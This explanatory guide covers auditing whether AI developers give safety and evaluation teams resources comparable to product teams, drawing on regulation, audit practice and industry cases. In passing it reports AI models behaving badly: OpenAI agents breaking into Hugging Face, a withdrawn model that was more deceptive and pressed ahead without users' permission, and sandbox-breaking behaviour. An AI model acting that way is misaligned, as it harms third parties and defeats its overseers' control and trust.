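# How to audit whether an AI developer's safety and evaluation teams are resourced comparably to its product teams

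## What safety and evaluation teams do, and how separation can be nominal

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models and sells access to them. Leading developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have teams whose main job is to find, study or reduce harm from the company's own models. These teams make up the safety function, which includes an evaluation function that tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour before and after release. The product teams build, improve, launch and sell the models and the services based on them.

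An audit of safety resourcing examines whether the safety function has the staff, money, computing power and authority to do its work, and how its treatment compares with that of product teams. "Comparable" can mean parity or adequacy. Parity means that the safety function gets resources on the same terms as product teams, though not necessarily in the same amount. Adequacy means that it has enough for the safety work that the developer's risks and public commitments require. A company where every team is short of computing power could have parity without adequacy. A safety team's separation from product work is nominal if the team exists on the organisation chart but lacks the means or standing to do its job.

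Outsiders have little information about the size of developers' safety teams. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which it and a panel of experts grade nine developers. For the index, it asked companies to name their technical safety teams and give their size in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full working time, so four people who each spend a quarter of their time on a team count as one. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, which was "10+".

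### The main jobs

Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find out why it behaves as it does. Results can take years and may not be tied to a particular product launch. The work still needs a lot of compute (computing power, which companies often count in chip-hours), because testing an idea about training usually requires training a model.

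Dangerous-capability evaluators try to find out what harm a model could do if misused or acting on its own initiative, such as whether it could help a novice make a known pathogen. Much of their effort goes into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities through prompting, tools or further training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Evaluators who lack staff or time will tend to underestimate how dangerous a model is, which favors launching it.

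Some evaluations are automated question sets that cost little to repeat, while others take many hours of people's time. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, the company ran two exercises in which people worked with the model on hard scientific problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, 13 of 16 participants in the first exercise and 14 of 16 in the second thought the task was impossible within 16 hours without the model. If everyone used the full 16 hours, the two exercises took 512 hours of participants' time, or 64 eight-hour days, not counting grading.

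Safeguards staff build barriers around a model and deal with people who try to get past them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists techniques that include filtering dangerous material out of training data, making a model "unlearn" specific knowledge, monitoring users, and running classifiers, which are automated filters that flag or block risky exchanges. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Claude Mythos 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than those on its predecessor, and Anthropic considers them just as robust. Paying customers benefit directly from this change, so it is hard to say whether the engineers who achieved it were doing safety work or product work. A developer that wants a large safety headcount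 has a reason to count them as safety staff.

Risk governance is the committee work of using test results to make decisions. It usually starts from a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two documents, a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and recommends to the company's leadership whether to deploy.

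Product teams collect data, train models, tune them into useful assistants, run the servers, and build and sell applications. Some of this overlaps with safety work, since someone who tunes a model to be honest about its mistakes is both improving the product and aligning it. The division between teams also changes over time. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes OpenAI teams split by time horizon, with one for existing products, one for the next frontier models and one, called Superalignment, for future superintelligent systems. OpenAI later dissolved Superalignment and distributed its work elsewhere, and in 2026 it disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* recounts. An auditor who counts teams by name may therefore get a different count each year, even if nobody's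 work has changed.

### One model from training to release

Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model's release process. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes on its tests of a model.) The company took snapshots of the model at various points during training, and it also had a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Evaluators need the snapshots to see trends before the final model exists. They need the helpful-only version because they learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. They also need chips to run these versions while the training team wants every chip it can get.

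Models now need monitoring during training as well. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company expanded its monitoring of models that use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this takes an estimated 20% on top of the compute that the monitored models use to run. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Someone therefore has to be on call whenever training runs, including overnight. Covering one position for all 168 hours of a week takes a little over four people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

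The next step for Mythos Preview was internal use. A company's own staff normally start using a new model well before the public does, and a misbehaving model could damage the company's systems. Anthropic was worried by early signs of strong capabilities, so it held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access on 24 February 2026, the first time it had done so. The review was short, but safety staff could have said no before access widened. The order has been different at OpenAI, which the Future of Life Institute advised to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after.

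Anthropic's own staff and outside groups, including government organisations, then carried out the main round of testing. They found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's specialists wrote up their findings and collected internal feedback, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has the final word on such assessments, determined how the model changed the company's published view of its risks. Anthropic then released the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity, and said that its safety framework had not required this restriction. So the most consequential safety decision about the model came from outside the formal process, and an auditor would want to know who made it and whether the evaluators took part.

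Anthropic also admitted that late in the evaluation it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. This is a fairly strong argument for slack in the schedule, because evaluators who finish on the last possible day have no time to find their own mistakes.

The work continues after release. Someone has to update classifiers as users find ways around them, investigate abuse, pay outsiders who report weaknesses, and restrict the model if something goes wrong.

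OpenAI now moves models through three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model advances, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. Each added checkpoint gives safety staff another chance to influence the outcome but also another document to write, so the checks become less thorough if the team does not grow.

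Outside assessments give a rough sense of what a thorough evaluation takes. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations examine its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is two person-years on two related questions, whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI is also supplying model checkpoints, training data, compute and conversations with its researchers. An internal team of any size would struggle to match this work with less access.

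### Why developers separate safety from product work

The main reason to separate safety teams from product teams is conflict of interest. Someone whose bonus and reputation depend on a launch is badly placed to judge whether it is safe. Companies keep the sales department from auditing the accounts for much the same reason. A separate team can act as a counterweight, as Tom's Guide puts it, though there is also a serious case for placing safety staff inside product teams, where they can catch problems earlier.

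Separation also protects slow work from product deadlines. Customers complain when a product launch slips, but nobody outside the company notices when an interpretability project slips by six months. If the same manager controls both, that manager will keep borrowing the researchers for the launch, with good reasons each time. A separate team with its own budget and manager has some defence against this, provided that the team can actually spend the budget and the manager can refuse requests for staff.

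### Four ways separation can be nominal

The simplest failure is too few people. A developer might have a dedicated evaluation team with its own director and its own page on the company website, but only four members. If the company's safety framework commits it to testing every major model in four areas of risk, each member would cover one area alone. Nobody could check anyone else's work, and when the biology specialist went on leave, the company would fall back on last year's automated questions. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But xAI did not return the institute's survey, so the finding rests on public material and does not show how many people work on safety there.

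A developer can also promise safety funding and not deliver all of it. Suppose it announces $100 million for safety research over two years, but its finance department has released only $30 million by the end of the second year. Part of that came as time on older chips, where any product job can interrupt a safety experiment. The usable compute, meaning what the team could use after allowing for slower chips and interrupted jobs, is a small fraction of what the developer announced. OpenAI's unmet pledge of compute to its Superalignment team is the best-known real example.

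Suppose an evaluation team has plenty of staff and chips and needs three weeks for a full round of tests, but receives the final model six days before launch. The evaluators run the automated tests, drop the expert trials and most of the elicitation, and truthfully report that they found no dangerous capability. Readers cannot tell that report from one based on three weeks of testing. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI before resigning in 2026, wrote that as the company sprints between launches "it is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson saw the process from the inside but is one person, so an auditor should settle the disagreement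 by comparing the dates on which evaluators received each model with the dates on which the company shipped it.

Finally, a safety team can have all the resources it needs but no power over launch decisions. For example, its evaluators might finish on time and recommend a delay, but the executive responsible for the revenue target launches anyway without recording why. An override is a decision by senior management to proceed against the safety function's recommendation. Overrides are sometimes justified, since safety staff can be too cautious and someone has to weigh the trade-offs. But if they are frequent or unrecorded, the team's role is nominal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets leadership approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with a board committee overseeing those decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override.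 It also could not determine which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of executives.

Formal rules don't settle how a company behaves in practice. OpenAI scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to press ahead without users' permission. The safety team may have had real influence over that decision, but thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, notes that chief executive Sam Altman attributed it to the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If so, safety and commercial interest favored the same decision. A better test of the safety team's authority would be whether OpenAI held back a model with similar problems that customers would have loved.

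### Developer A

One of these failures can mask another, and headcount is the easiest thing to advertise. An invented company, Developer A, has 2,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are technical staff in model development and product. Those 1,000 are one possible comparison group, meaning the staff or spending against which an auditor measures the safety function. Developer A says publicly that it has "240 safety staff, 12% of the company".

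The division is correct, but the figure of 240 safety staff depends on whom the company counted. It could include engineers who spend one day a week on safety, or people whose main job is to reduce customer complaints about blocked requests. Even if all 240 work full time on safety, they could still be too few for the models that Developer A builds. They might also have to wait for chips, receive each model six days before launch, or write recommendations that no executive has to answer.

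## Choosing what to compare and what counts as enough

Suppose all 240 of the invented Developer A's safety staff actually work on safety, and none are among its 1,000 technical staff in model development and product. They make up 12% of the company's 2,000 employees, but 19% of the two groups combined. The company could also say it has 24 safety staff for every 100 people who build models and products. All three figures are correct, and a press office will publish the one that makes the company look best.

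The safety function's share of all employees is the least useful measure. If Developer A hired 400 salespeople, it would fall to 10% although nothing about safety had changed. A better comparison group is the people who compete with the safety function for recruits, chips and executives' attention, which here means the 1,000 technical staff. The auditor should choose the group before seeing the numbers and keep it the same from year to year.

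### Three yardsticks

The simplest standard is to require the developer to devote at least a fixed share of its staff, money or compute to safety, perhaps a tenth, a third or half. This is easy to understand, and fairly easy to check once the auditor has decided who counts. But it doesn't show whether the team can use the resources it has on paper, or whether they are enough for the job.

Parity of terms means that the company treats safety staff as well as product staff. To assess it, an auditor checks whether safety staff get the same pay and rank as product staff with similar experience, whether their managers can reach senior executives as easily, and whether the company refuses their requests about as often. These checks can expose a large safety team that everyone ignores, but they don't show whether a team is big enough, because a team of four can have excellent pay and get every chip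 it asks for. Refusal rates can also mislead, since managers who expect a refusal stop asking. Identical terms are sometimes inappropriate. For example, if product staff earn a bonus when a model launches on time, evaluators should not have the same bonus.

To judge adequacy, the auditor lists what the developer has promised to do and what its models' risks require, estimates the people, chips and weeks this would take, and compares the estimate with what the team has. This comparison comes closest to what outsiders care about, but the estimate involves a lot of judgement. It can also favour developers that promise less, because a developer that commits to testing for one kind of risk needs fewer evaluators than one that commits to four. The auditor therefore has to include work that the risks require even if the developer hasn't promised to do it.

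A developer can easily pass on one measure and fail on another. The table shows three more invented companies, which build equally capable models, have made the same commitments, and each need 80 safety staff to do the work properly.

| Invented company | Safety staff among technical staff | Compute requests refused: safety / product | A third of staff? | Parity of terms? | Enough staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
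| Developer B | 50 of 150 (33%) | 60% / 20% | Yes | No | No |
| Developer C | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 25% / 25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developer D | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 25% / 25% | No | Yes | No |

A third of Developer B's technical staff work on safety, but it is still 30 safety staff short and refuses most of their requests for compute. Developer C has a smaller percentage of its staff working on safety, but it is the only developer with enough of them. An audit that looked only at refusal rates could not distinguish Developer C from Developer D.

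### The case for a third

The best-known call for a fixed share is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which urged major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper, by prominent AI researchers and other academics, came out a week before an international summit on AI safety (Reuters, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, 2023), and *Science* published it the following May.

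They begin with the stakes, which include large-scale loss of life and an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. Given those stakes, they think preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. They cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. They also argue that training bigger models often improves capability but won't by itself solve the main safety problems, so those problems need dedicated researchers. Because few people have worked on many of these problems, extra effort has a good chance of making progress.

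These are good reasons to spend much more than 1–3%, but none of them justifies a third over a quarter or a half. Bengio and colleagues describe a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, but a company that spent a third of its research budget on safety and the rest on capabilities would still be spending twice as much on capabilities. Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, according to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*. The third is probably better read as a statement of priorities than as an estimate of what the work costs.

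Nobody outside the companies knows how far they are from resourcing safety comparably to product. In the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?*, Hinton asserts that 99% of corporate investment goes to making models smarter and 1% to safety. That may be about right, but it isn't a measurement, and developers that won't disclose the size of their safety teams are unlikely to publish the accounts needed to check it.

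The comparison also depends on how safety is defined. Bengio and colleagues want to fund research that includes interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, making models reliable in unfamiliar situations and reducing their biases. Product engineers already do some of this work because customers dislike unreliable models. A developer could therefore move closer to a third by relabelling existing work, and its figure would not be comparable with a count of people whose main job is safety.

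A common objection to fixed shares is that risk does not scale with revenue. If a developer doubles its sales by signing up more customers for an existing model, testing that model for dangerous capabilities costs no more than before. A start-up with no revenue that trains an equally capable model needs the same tests. Some safety work, such as monitoring users for abuse, does grow with sales, so the right share depends on the mix of work. The objection is weaker against a share of research spending, which Bengio and colleagues proposed, because research budgets track the capability of future models more closely than sales do. The link is still loose, since a developer might spend heavily on making its models cheaper to run, which would add little danger.

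The other main objection is that spending measures inputs rather than results. A safety team can waste money, or produce excellent research that nobody applies to the company's models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that critical research on managing AI risks remains undone, but cautions that scientific progress may be neither sufficient nor even the main bottleneck. Bengio and colleagues similarly don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time, and they also call for government oversight and firm safety commitments from the companies.

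I think both objections rule out using a fixed share to decide whether safety teams have enough resources, but it is still useful as a warning sign. People can use it without agreeing on how dangerous the models are, and executives find it hard to explain away. If a developer's research budget triples while its safety budget doubles, a safety share of 6% falls to 4%, and the board should want to know why. A high share deserves much less weight, since Developer B had one.

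Shares and parity are also more useful than adequacy for auditing open-ended research. An auditor can estimate how many people it takes to test a model in four areas of risk or to staff an overnight rota, but not how many alignment researchers are enough, because nobody knows what solving alignment would require.

### The Justice Department's questions

The most detailed official questions about parity come from outside AI, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). When prosecutors investigate a company for a crime, they use this document to judge its compliance programme, meaning the staff and procedures that are supposed to prevent and detect lawbreaking. Their judgement can affect the form of any prosecution or settlement and the size of the penalty.

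One of the guidance's three basic questions is whether the programme has the resources and power to work in practice. Prosecutors compare compliance with the company's other strategic functions in pay, rank, reporting line, resources and access to key decision-makers. They ask about turnover, and whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff raised concerns. They also ask whether it has refused requests for resources, and why.

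Covington's *DOJ Updates Guidance for Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) explains that, since the September 2024 revision, prosecutors look for an imbalance between the technology and resources a company uses to capture market opportunities and those it uses to detect and reduce risks. The same comparison works very well for AI developers and can reveal problems that a headcount would miss. For example, product engineers might have unlimited use of the company's best coding agents while the evaluation team has a monthly cap, or the sales team might be able to query live usage data while the people investigating abuse wait two days for an extract.

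The guidance disclaims any "rigid formula". Whether resources are sufficient depends on the company's size, structure and risk profile, so prosecutors end up considering both parity and adequacy. The comparison with AI safety is limited because a compliance department mostly applies rules written by others, while part of a safety function tries to solve open scientific problems. The guidance also doesn't require a particular level of staffing, and it matters legally only when prosecutors are considering a company's conduct.

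The 2024 edition still appears to be current. Under its 2026 corporate enforcement policy, the department still expects companies to have effective, risk-based compliance programmes, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

### The EU Code of Practice

In Europe, the nearest thing to a legal standard on safety resourcing is one measure in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code, drafted under the leadership of thirteen independent experts, helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the Act, which is binding, according to the European Commission's questions and answers. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The Act currently presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training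 took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Measure 8.2 requires a developer's management bodies to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four kinds of resources: people, money, access to information and knowledge, and compute. Other parts of the Code cover evaluators' time and who holds which responsibility. Measure 8.2 doesn't set a ratio or use product teams as a benchmark. A developer could give its safety function a hundredth of the compute that product teams get and still comply, if that were enough for the risks.

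This is an adequacy standard, and it is partly circular. Resources have to be appropriate for the risks, but the developer learns about the risks mainly from its own evaluators. If they lack the time to draw out a model's abilities, their report will make the model look safer than it is, and management can then conclude that a small team is appropriate. An auditor can break the circle by estimating what a thorough test would require before looking at the last test's results.

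An auditor can more easily check whether management has met its duty to oversee resources than whether those resources are "appropriate". Budget papers or minutes should show that directors or executives considered the safety function's resources and compared them with the risks. If Developer A can't produce any such records, its management has probably not done what the measure requires, however many safety staff it has. The Commission's 2026 report offers priorities for implementing the measure but concentrates on how to allocate responsibilities, so developers can still dispute much about what is appropriate.

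Signing the Code does not prove compliance with the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that developers may rely on it as evidence, but that it does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that official technical standards can provide. Even so, the Commission and a board of member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, but the Act still applies to it.

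The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Later that month its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can demand any information it needs to check compliance with the EU AI Act's safety duties. That could plausibly include staffing and compute records, which would be far better evidence than outside researchers have.

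### Grading safety frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes grading developers' safety frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria, with 21 more specific indicators. One indicator is whether the company commits enough time, money and talent to carry out its framework. Unrealistic deadlines count against the company as much as a lack of funds.

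Two other indicators concern the people doing the work. "Access to resources" covers whether they can quickly get the time, training, funding and information they need. A safety team that needs five signatures to run an urgent experiment would do badly on this indicator even if its annual budget were generous. "Autonomy" covers whether they are protected from people with competing interests. Alaga and colleagues give the product team as an example, and warn that even a well-resourced team may fail without autonomy.

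The rubric can help auditors choose questions, but it is a weak basis for pass marks. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart. They suggest grading through surveys of outside experts, surveys combined with workshops, or audits with access to confidential information and key staff. The choice matters a great deal because it determines what graders can see, and only the audits are likely to show whether a team waits five days for chips.

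Grading developers on their published frameworks can produce misleading scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 developers and finds risk culture neglected, with 8 of them scoring 10% or lower on it. xAI got 50% on one part of that topic for stating in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security". The Future of Life Institute, also working from public material, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A developer can write such a statement without funding any safety work, so an auditor should give it very little weight as evidence of resources.

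### California and New York

American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. The framework must cover the company's internal governance controls, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. Developers must also publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, and the law extends whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. None of these duties sets a minimum for staff, money or compute. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law foundational but limited. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is broadly similar. It requires published safety plans and incident reports but sets no resourcing ratio.

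These laws still help an auditor indirectly. Once a developer has published a framework that promises tests before every major release, the auditor can work out what those tests require and ask whether the company has the people to run them. But developers may respond by promising less. Whistleblower protection may matter more for resourcing than the published documents, because staff know when their team is badly under-resourced.

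### Whether safety staff should sit inside product teams

These comparisons assume that an auditor can tell safety staff from product staff, but there is a reasonable case for mixing them. An engineer who sits with the team building an AI agent learns in the first week that the agent will have access to users' email. The engineer can argue for limits while the design is still easy to change, whereas a separate evaluator might find out just before launch. Embedded staff also know the product better, which should improve their tests, and their colleagues are less likely to treat safety as another department's responsibility. The U.S. Department of Justice similarly says that compliance programmes should be "well-integrated into the company's operations and workforce".

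The objection to embedding is that it brings back the conflict of interest that separation is meant to avoid, since whoever runs the product team then controls the engineer's tasks, performance review and bonus. The same Justice Department guidance tells prosecutors to check whether compliance staff have enough autonomy from management and whether they have other duties. Alaga and colleagues would ideally separate the people who oversee a safety framework from the people who carry it out. Embedding also makes resources harder to trace. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team and distributed the work, outsiders could not easily tell whether the same amount of work continued.

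Embedding safety staff in product teams seems to make the most sense for people who build safeguards and the least sense for people who judge whether those safeguards work. Someone who builds a filter benefits from sitting beside the engineers whose product it protects. But someone who tries to break the filter, and then reports on whether the model is fit to launch, should not depend on the product manager for a promotion.

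If a developer embeds safety staff, the auditor should count only the time they spend on safety and find out who sets their pay and who can reassign them. It also helps to ask for cases where an embedded engineer objected to a launch, and to look at that engineer's next performance review.

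## Getting the evidence and judging how far to trust it

The developer holds nearly all the evidence, whichever measure an auditor picks. The most trustworthy records are usually those made at the time for another purpose. A company has to get its payroll right, because staff and tax authorities notice mistakes, but few people will notice if a slide about its "safety investment" is wrong. The auditor should ask for original files with their edit histories, going back far enough to cover several launches.

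### What to ask for

| Record | What it can establish | Main weakness | Check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated organisation charts | Which safety teams existed, and whom they reported to | People on the chart may do other work | Payroll, performance goals |
| Payroll by role | How many people the company paid, and at what grade | Titles can change while the work stays the same | Code changes, project records |
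| Approved and actual budgets | What management promised and what the team spent | Shared costs can inflate the total | Invoices, hiring dates |
| Compute scheduler logs | Who asked for chips, how long they waited, whose jobs the system cut off | Users choose their own project labels | Experiment records |
| Evaluation calendars | When testing should have started and finished | Staff may fill in dates afterwards | Logs of who opened the model |
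| Launch decision records | Who approved a launch, on what evidence and against whose advice | Authors know that lawyers may read them | Drafts and messages from that week |
| Refused requests | What teams asked for and did not get | People who expect a refusal stop asking | Interviews, early budget drafts |
| Exit interviews | Why people say they left | Leavers may want a reference or hold company shares | The auditor's own calls to leavers |

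The compute scheduler is the software that queues jobs and assigns chips to them. Its logs are probably the best single source on how a company treats its safety researchers, because they record every wait and interruption automatically.

Many companies won't have a list of refused requests, since managers often turn people down in a meeting or a chat message. The auditor can rebuild part of the list from budget drafts. If an evaluation team asked for 12 hires in October and the final budget in December allowed 5, the auditor can count the other 7 as refused.

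### Checking one record against another

To test the hypothetical Developer A's claim of 240 safety staff, the auditor would check each name against the payroll and note who writes that person's performance review. The auditor would then review what a sample of them worked on in the previous quarter. Someone who spent the quarter reducing customer complaints about blocked requests was doing product work, even if the org chart lists them under safety.

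A fairly small random sample can show that a headcount is heavily padded. If 48 of the 240 people listed were really doing other jobs, a sample of 10 would include none of them about 10% of the time, and a sample of 20 less than 1% of the time. Estimating how many people the company miscounted takes a larger sample.

The auditor also has to trace staff from the payroll to the chart. An auditor who starts with the chart can find people who shouldn't count as safety staff, but can't find product staff whom the company left out. If Developer A omits contractors who prepare training data from its comparison group, its safety function will look relatively larger.

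Dates need similar checks. Suppose a calendar shows testing from 1 June for a launch on 18 June, but the access logs show that no evaluator opened the final model until 12 June. The team then had six days with it instead of seventeen. There may be a good explanation, such as useful tests on an earlier version, so the auditor should ask before drawing a conclusion.

### Sampling without warning

A developer that knows which week an auditor will examine can make sure its safety and evaluation teams are well resourced that week. The auditor should therefore first ask the company to preserve all its logs and launch files, and name the weeks and launches to examine only on the day of the visit. The auditor should choose some weeks at random, to see how the company normally behaves, and add the fortnight before a major launch, when product teams want as many chips as they can get.

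The company shouldn't choose which launch the auditors examine either. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* against "portfolio blindness", auditing a company's most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. A developer might give evaluators a month with its flagship model and two days with each of the cheaper models it ships in between.

### Interviewing staff apart from their managers

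METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed in October 2026 that developers allow private staff interviews, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Privacy matters a great deal in a resourcing audit because staff who answer honestly may be criticizing the person who sets their pay. The auditor should choose whom to interview, keep managers and company lawyers out of the room, and interview enough people that nobody can tell who made a particular remark.

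Questions about recent events work better than requests for opinions. Almost any AI researcher will say no to "Do you have enough compute?", but "When did you last ask for chips, and how long did you wait?" has an answer the auditor can check in the scheduler logs. The auditor should ask product engineers the same question, since a five-day wait for safety researchers doesn't show a disparity if product engineers wait five days too. It is best to interview executives last, when the auditor has records to show them.

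### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit's assurance level is how much confidence its conclusions deserve, given what the auditor could see and check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in seeing the levels adopted. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates, and the dates are its forecasts as of January 2026.

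| Level | Time and cost | Access most relevant to resourcing | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Organisation chart, list of key staff, written statements, some interviews | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Compute allocation records, decision records, interviews across safety, security, policy and product | Early to mid-2026 |
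| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any record or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety, detailed compute accounts | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent audit teams, short-notice inspections, tests of the hardware itself | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can find sloppiness, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively lying. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment, and an AAL-4 audit should expose even determined deception. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need AAL-4 to verify an international agreement.

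AAL-2 now looks feasible where a developer cooperates. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training compute and headcount. A resourcing audit would need much of the same access, though METR was not auditing how Anthropic resources safety. The paper that gave dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon, and in January it called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

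Brundage and colleagues wrote the levels for safety and security claims in general, so matching them to resourcing claims takes some judgement. AAL-1 is enough to establish that Developer A has a safety team whose head reports to the chief executive. Verifying the figure of 240 requires AAL-2 plus access to payroll. AAL-2 also suits claims about particular launches, such as whether evaluators had three weeks with a given model. A claim by Developer A that its executives have never overridden the safety function requires AAL-3, because a single unrecorded exception would make it false, and an auditor who only samples launches could easily miss that exception.

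Compute shares are hard to verify because the auditor has to confirm that the company's records of total use are complete. Suppose the records show that safety teams used 5 million of the company's 50 million chip-hours, or 10%. If the records leave out a training run of another 50 million, the true share is 5%. An auditor working at AAL-2 can check the 5 million fairly well, but needs AAL-3 to rule out a missing run. No resourcing claim seems to need AAL-4 unless governments write compute shares into a treaty.

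### Compute accounting and selective disclosure

Compute accounting means tracking a company's use of computing power systematically enough to verify what it did with its chips. It is technically hard, and Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower levels will have to take claims about compute use on trust. They add that gaps in a company's accounts could mean that it doesn't understand its own activities or that it is trying to mislead the auditor. Either would be bad for a safety team. For example, executives who don't know who used the chips can't tell whether the safety team got the compute they promised it.

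A developer can also mislead an auditor by providing accurate records but withholding unfavorable ones. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs, comparing public documents with private ones, protected channels for employees, and bounties for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they want auditors to count the refusal against it (an adverse inference). A fair process should settle disputes over access.

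The adverse inference removes the reward for withholding records. If Developer A released launch records for four models and withheld those for a fifth without a good reason, the auditor could reasonably assume that the fifth launch went badly for the evaluators, and should not just average the other four. If the company never kept the records, the auditor should report their absence as a sign of weak management, not as evidence of concealment.

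### Who pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay must not depend on the findings, but they don't think this is enough. An auditor may still expect to lose future work or access after a harsh report, and other industries have repeatedly had problems when companies chose their own auditors. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company would have to provide the money. Other fields often consider an audit firm's independence threatened once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that this limit may be too low for frontier AI, because there are so few clients.

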